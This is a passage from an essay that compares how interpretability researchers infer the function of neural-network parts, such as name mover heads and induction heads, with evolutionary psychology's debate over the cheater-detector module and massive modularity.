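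Suppose researchers remove an attention head, and the model becomes less likely to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The head might copy whichever name it attends to, suppress the name that appears twice, or boost whichever name comes first. Any of these would explain the result, so the researchers need experiments whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

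| Experiment | Copies the name it attends to | Suppresses the repeated name | Boosts the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | Preference for "Mary" falls | Preference for "Mary" falls | Preference for "Mary" falls |
| Check each name's score after the removal | "Mary" falls | "John" rises | "Mary" falls |
| Begin with "When John and Mary" instead, then remove the head | Preference for "Mary" falls | Preference for "Mary" falls | Preference for "Mary" rises |

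Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, and the results are good evidence that they copy names.

The label also suggests that the heads copy only names. If a head would copy "piano" just as well, "copying head" would be a better label. GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for names and for questions about colours, so some of them probably do something broader than moving names.

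A claim about a part's role should also predict what will stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends working out where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should hardly change. For example, removing a name mover should have little direct effect on the scores of names it wasn't attending to.

Behaviour can also help identify a part's role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying unusual cases and patterns of failure, because different methods of doing a task fail in different ways. OpenAI's sparse model provided this kind of evidence when a long list made it leave out a bracket.

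A claim about a cheater detector's role has to specify its input and output. Pietraszewski and Wertz take the input to be an attempt to cheat and the output to be a signal to other systems, which organize a response. Experiments with the selection task have mostly tested the input. The experiments on memory for cheaters' faces came closer to testing the output, but they found a similar memory advantage for the faces of people who had done something disgusting.

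Pietraszewski and Wertz also ask whether a proposed mechanism is computationally adequate, meaning that it would solve the problem without human help if built exactly as described. "It notices cheaters" is not an adequate description, because it leaves out how the mechanism determines what counts as a benefit and whether the other person meant to cheat.

### From a problem to a mechanism

Even a complete account of what a part does leaves open why it exists. Evolutionary psychologists often answer with an argument from design, which starts with a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly and works out what a solution would need. Atkinson and Wheeler (2003), in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning*, describe how Cosmides and Tooby applied it to social exchange:

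1. They began with the theory of reciprocal altruism, according to which a tendency to help non-relatives can evolve if the recipients return the help.
2. They narrowed this down to a specific problem, which is detecting cheaters.
3. They listed what a mind would need in order to manage exchanges. It would have to weigh costs and benefits whatever the goods were, recognize individuals, remember past dealings with them, communicate its own wants and understand other people's.
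4. They looked for such features in people, using the selection task among other methods.

The argument is somewhat persuasive because researchers can use it to predict features before anyone has looked for them. Natural selection is also the only known natural process that builds complex machinery suited to a purpose. If a mechanism has many features that fit one problem closely, chance is a poor explanation.

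Researchers can also reason backwards, from an ability to the problem it might have solved. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey noticed that primates seem more intelligent than they need to be to find food and get around, and suggested that life in complicated groups had favoured intelligence. Later studies found that primate species with larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. This reasoning is riskier without such independent evidence, because researchers can usually think of some problem that a known ability would have solved.

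### By-products and the burden of proof

A feature can suit a purpose very well without existing for it. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin illustrated this with St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Its spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces between the rounded arches that support a dome, are a by-product of putting a dome on arches. Yet mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had wanted somewhere to put mosaics.

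Cosmides and Tooby agree that by-products are common. Their own standard for an adaptation is that it must be especially well designed for its function and that no by-product explanation is better. Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology: The Burdens of Proof*, argues that they state this standard but don't apply it. Lloyd lists three things that their experiments didn't examine:

- whether the supposed detector is a well-defined biological trait
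- whether people with different versions of it differ in reproductive success
- whether an adaptation explains it better than the alternatives do

The demand about reproductive success seems too strict. If everyone has nearly the same detector, there are few differences to study, and differences in how many children people have today may be weak evidence of selection in the distant past. But Lloyd is right that an experiment with cards can't distinguish a mechanism that evolved to detect cheaters from one that people acquired by learning.

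Lloyd proposes instead that people evolved a flexible social intelligence that lets them learn the details of social life as they grow up. Cosmides and Tooby point out that people have strong intuitions about exchange without explicit instruction. Lloyd replies that other primates also develop complex social skills with little explicit instruction, so a lack of instruction doesn't show that a skill is unlearned.

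Lloyd also questions the supposed fit between the mechanism and the problem. The selection task requires people to turn over only the necessary cards, but someone worried about cheaters might do better to turn over all of them. Turning over fewer would be an advantage only if time or effort mattered, and Lloyd finds no evidence that they did. The Shiwiar did often choose extra cards.

The theory also defines costs and benefits as whatever people perceive them to be, while natural selection depends on real effects on reproduction. People's perceptions could have matched those effects well enough on average, as a taste for sugar once led people to nourishing food. Lloyd objects that Cosmides and Tooby provide no evidence of such a match.

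### Does evolution favour a mind full of modules?

Proponents of massive modularity apply the argument from design to the whole mind. Human ancestors had to find food, shelter and mates, among other things. Cosmides and Tooby argue that specialized mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general mechanisms do, so natural selection should have produced many of them.

In *Modularity and Relevance*, Sperber (2005) starts from biology, quoting the psychologist Randy Gallistel's observation that specialized mechanisms are so common in living things that nobody thinks it necessary to state this as a general principle. Gallistel finds it odd that most theories of learning still assume a single general-purpose process. Sperber has called massive modularity an "extremist thesis" and proposed it only as a tentative answer.

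Samuels objects to the claim that specialized problems need specialized mechanisms. A restaurant that serves fifty dishes doesn't need fifty cooks, since one cook can follow fifty recipes. Similarly, a mind could have a few general mechanisms that use a large collection of specialized programs or knowledge. Such a mind would solve specialized problems well, as the theory predicts. Losing one recipe would remove one dish and leave the rest, so finding a patient who had lost only the ability to detect cheaters would not settle whether that ability has its own mechanism.

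Carruthers has three further arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with the main objections.

The first argument is that complex living things evolve in small steps. This is possible only if evolution can change one part without disrupting the others, so a complex mind should consist of parts that can change separately. Woodward and Cowie object to this requirement, which is much stronger than the uncontroversial idea that the mind has components of some kind. Many traits can't change separately. For example, the number of lungs a person has depends on the same developmental processes that make the body two-sided, and the growth of one brain area is tied to the growth of others. These examples show that separate change is not always possible, but it could still be common.

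Carruthers also argues that animal minds consist of modules and that the human mind evolved from animal minds by small additions. But evidence that animals have specialized ways of learning doesn't show that these are modules in his sense. Even if they are, many small additions could together produce something that is no longer modular.

His last argument is that a mind that considered everything it knew before each decision would never have time to decide anything, so each of its parts must have access to only some of the information. Samuels replies that a part only has to use a limited amount of information. Someone with a phone can reach billions of web pages, but can still look up a train time in a few seconds.

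Fodor's main objection is that a mind made only of modules couldn't direct information to the right one. Before a module for detecting cheaters can process a situation, something has to recognize the situation as an exchange. Whatever does this must handle situations of every kind, so it can't be a specialized module.

The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered by comparing modules to enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecules and act only on those that fit. Modules could likewise share a common pool of information and each pick out what matches its own template, without a central sorter. But whether a situation matches the template for an exchange depends on what people want and intend, so the mind must understand much of the situation before the detector can start.

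These objections show that general facts about evolution and computation don't establish that the mind is massively modular, though it may still be.

Carruthers separates the question of whether the mind has modules from the question of whether natural selection or learning produced them. A general learning process might gradually create specialized parts in each person. Dobs and colleagues found that general training gave image-recognition networks separate parts for faces and objects, so learning can produce such parts in principle. Finding a module is therefore not enough to infer that natural selection shaped it for its present job, although the networks don't show that children develop modules in the same way.

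### How finely should one divide a problem?

The argument from design starts with a problem, but a single problem can often be divided into several. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths call this the grain problem. They ask whether choosing a mate is one problem or a collection of smaller ones, such as finding someone healthy and finding someone who will be a good parent. Nature doesn't determine where one problem ends and another begins, so a researcher's choice may be arbitrary.

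One solution would be to find the mechanisms first. If people use a single mechanism to choose a mate, that would be a reason to count mate choice as a single problem. Atkinson and Wheeler reply that mechanisms are just as hard to divide. They borrow an example from Lewontin, who asked whether the unit that evolved is the leg, the foot or a single toe.

Atkinson and Wheeler nevertheless think that evolutionary psychologists can live with the difficulty. Researchers can explain an ability at several levels instead of choosing a single correct one, as long as the explanations fit together. They can also use evidence about mechanisms to correct their ideas about problems, and vice versa. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of neural networks. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and recommend judging a division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict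 and change what the network does.

This answer is reasonable for explaining how people reason about exchange. It is less helpful for defending the claim that a mechanism is for detecting cheaters rather than broken rules in general, because that claim depends on a particular level.

The psychologist Denise Cummins proposed the broader mechanism, also on evolutionary grounds. Many animals live in ranked groups, where high-ranking animals benefit from noticing when others break the rules and low-ranking ones benefit from knowing what they can get away with. Cummins argues that these benefits led to the evolution of a single system for reasoning about what is permitted, required or forbidden. Both theories are plausible on evolutionary grounds, so they can only be distinguished by evidence that people treat some rules differently from others, such as the effects of benefit and intention in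 the selection task.

Sterelny and Griffiths also doubt that social problems stay the same for long enough. When people get better at catching cheaters, cheaters find new tricks, so the problem keeps changing. This objection is serious against a detector that recognizes particular tricks, but weaker against one that looks for benefits taken without meeting a requirement, since that description could fit new tricks too.

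### What early development can show

Cummins cites studies in which children of about three or four were much better at reasoning about deontic rules than about factual ones. Like adults, the children tended to look for violations of deontic rules and for confirmation of factual ones. Evolutionary psychologists could see this as evidence that the ability is not learned, since such young children have had little time to learn it.

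But three-year-olds have a lot of experience with rules. Adults tell them every day that they can go outside if they put on a coat, or have dessert if they finish their vegetables. The children have much less reason to test factual claims. The early difference might therefore come from practice.

These findings are also about deontic rules in general, so they fit Cummins's broad system at least as well as they fit a mechanism for detecting cheaters. Evidence for the narrower theory would have to show that children do better when somebody might be cheating than when somebody might have broken an equally familiar rule by accident.

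The age at which a trait appears is weak evidence of whether it evolved or was learned. Many people can ride a bicycle by the age of six, but nobody thinks natural selection produced a mechanism for cycling. Adult teeth and beards appear late, but neither is learned.

Lloyd suggests testing this more directly by identifying the experience a learned skill would require, finding societies where children get different amounts of it, and checking whether their reasoning differs accordingly. The study of the Shiwiar did part of this by testing people with little experience of schools and markets, but it didn't measure their experience of rules and bargains, which every society has. If reasoning about cheaters stayed the same despite large differences in the relevant experience, learning would become a less likely explanation.

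### Must a module be separate from everything else?

Psychologists also disagree about what evidence a proposed module needs. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, gives the cheater detector as an example of how little agreement there is on methods for justifying one.

Pietraszewski and Wertz think critics have been asking for the wrong evidence. In their view, Fodor divides the mind into a central self, which can draw on everything a person knows, and modules that lie outside its control. Evolutionary psychologists instead describe the mind entirely as mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. On this description, the central self is also the work of mechanisms, so it makes no sense to ask whether a module is separate from it.

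They think this misunderstanding has led people to imagine a sealed computer for every problem. Finding that two abilities share a process would refute that view, but different procedures can share parts. Making a chair and making a canoe, for example, can both involve the same saw. The mechanisms for social exchange might likewise share parts with those for understanding other people's thoughts.

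They also reject the demand to show that a narrow mechanism isn't part of a broader one. They compare it to doubting that somebody owns a kitchen sink until that person shows that the sink isn't part of the kitchen. The comparison works if the narrow mechanism exists, but critics of the cheater detector often doubt that it does. People may detect cheaters with a general ability rather than a part specifically for cheaters, just as someone can wash lettuce in a kitchen sink without owning a sink specifically for lettuce.

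Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that most people on both sides have been arguing about domain specificity, which doesn't require a central self. Whether all mental mechanisms handle narrow domains and whether each has its own brain circuitry are factual questions, and agreeing on a level of description doesn't settle them.

Pietraszewski and Wertz call massive modularity "boringly axiomatic", because everything in the mind must be an evolved function, a by-product or noise. Egeland accepts that an evolved mind contains mechanisms with functions, but denies that evolutionary theory implies that they are narrow. To illustrate, he uses a simplified form of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait:

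change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w.

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the individual's fitness, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with higher values of the trait tend to be fitter. Suppose the half of a population with a trait leave three offspring each, and the half without it leave two. If z is 1 for those with the trait and 0 for the rest, the covariance is 0.25 and the average fitness is 2.5. If offspring resemble their parents, the proportion with the trait rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The calculation is the same whether the trait is a cheater detector or a general improvement in memory.

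Egeland recommends that researchers say which properties they mean by "module" and derive predictions that could turn out false. For example, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is surprising if the mind consists of independent, specialized modules. Defenders of massive modularity can answer that modules share parts. This would be more convincing if they said in advance which parts are shared and which scores should therefore rise and fall together.

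Pietraszewski and Wertz are right that a purely functional claim doesn't require a separate piece of brain. Two functions can share parts, so finding shared parts doesn't refute the claim that both functions exist. But each functional claim still requires evidence that people process the proposed inputs differently from similar ones, that the described steps could do the job, and that the output has the predicted effects. A claim that the function evolved also needs evidence about its origin.

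### Looking back through training

Researchers can save copies of a neural network during training, called checkpoints, and examine them to see when a part appeared. They can also train the network again with a different design or different data. They can't do the same with humans, because nobody can go back and watch human reasoning evolve or rerun human evolution without cheaters.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, used several of these methods. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, they help the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reaches "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues examined more than 30 transformers at many points in training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just as the models became much better at using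 earlier text to predict later text.

Many things change at once during training, so the timing could be a coincidence. Ordinary one-layer models can't form induction heads, and they didn't show the sudden improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form the heads, one-layer models showed the improvement too. This is much stronger evidence than timing alone that the heads and the improvement are connected. For large models, the evidence was still mostly correlational.

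Changing the training data comes closer to testing why an ability exists. In another 2022 study, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers to label handwritten characters. The models learned to use examples from earlier in the sequence when the same characters tended to appear close together, but tended to memorize the labels when characters were spread evenly. The experiment tested an ability rather than a particular circuit, but it shows how researchers can trace what a network learns to a property of its training data.

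The same approach could test the origin of the name movers. Researchers would train the model again on the same text, without any sentences about one person giving something to another. If heads that copy names still appeared, the claim that they exist because of such sentences would be wrong or too narrow. As a control, the researchers would train another model with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed. They would also repeat the training several times, since networks can turn out differently by chance.

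A part's history can also show that its function has changed, as with the neuron that first detected the letters "iy" and later responded to "do it yourself".

Retraining a large model is expensive, and a model trained without certain sentences might develop the same heads for a different reason. But such experiments make claims about origin much easier to test in a network than in the human mind.

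### Do brains and language models point to a general principle?

Han and colleagues found a partial division in language models between language and three kinds of reasoning, which resembles a division in the human brain. This resemblance may suggest, but does not establish, that any system that handles these problems well will divide them this way.

Biologists draw similar conclusions when unrelated species evolve the same solution. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good way to fly. But language models aren't independent of people, because they learn from text that people wrote. If human minds separate physics from feelings, human writing may do so too, and a model could pick up the division from the text. Finding the division in both people and models is therefore poor evidence that the subject matter naturally divides that way.

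Han and colleagues checked the influence of wording in their test problems, but not in the models' training text. They also chose tasks to represent four domains already familiar from neuroscience, so they were less likely to find other ways of dividing the mind.

Networks that learn from other material are a better test. The image-recognition networks with separate parts for faces and objects learned from photographs, although people had still chosen the categories. The small networks that Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained to do arithmetic used no human writing, and their weights became more specialized when the researchers penalized large weights. This supports the narrower principle that pressure to use fewer connections encourages separate parts, but it doesn't suggest that those parts should correspond to language, physics or social life.

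Researchers could also train one model on text that keeps physical and social problems apart and another on stories that constantly mix them. If both models developed the same division, it would more likely come from the problems themselves than from how the text was organized.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the outside world, because a model can reproduce its training data by a different method from the one that generated the data. Finding separate neurons for social reasoning in a language model is a reason to look for something similar in people, but only experiments on people can show whether it exists.
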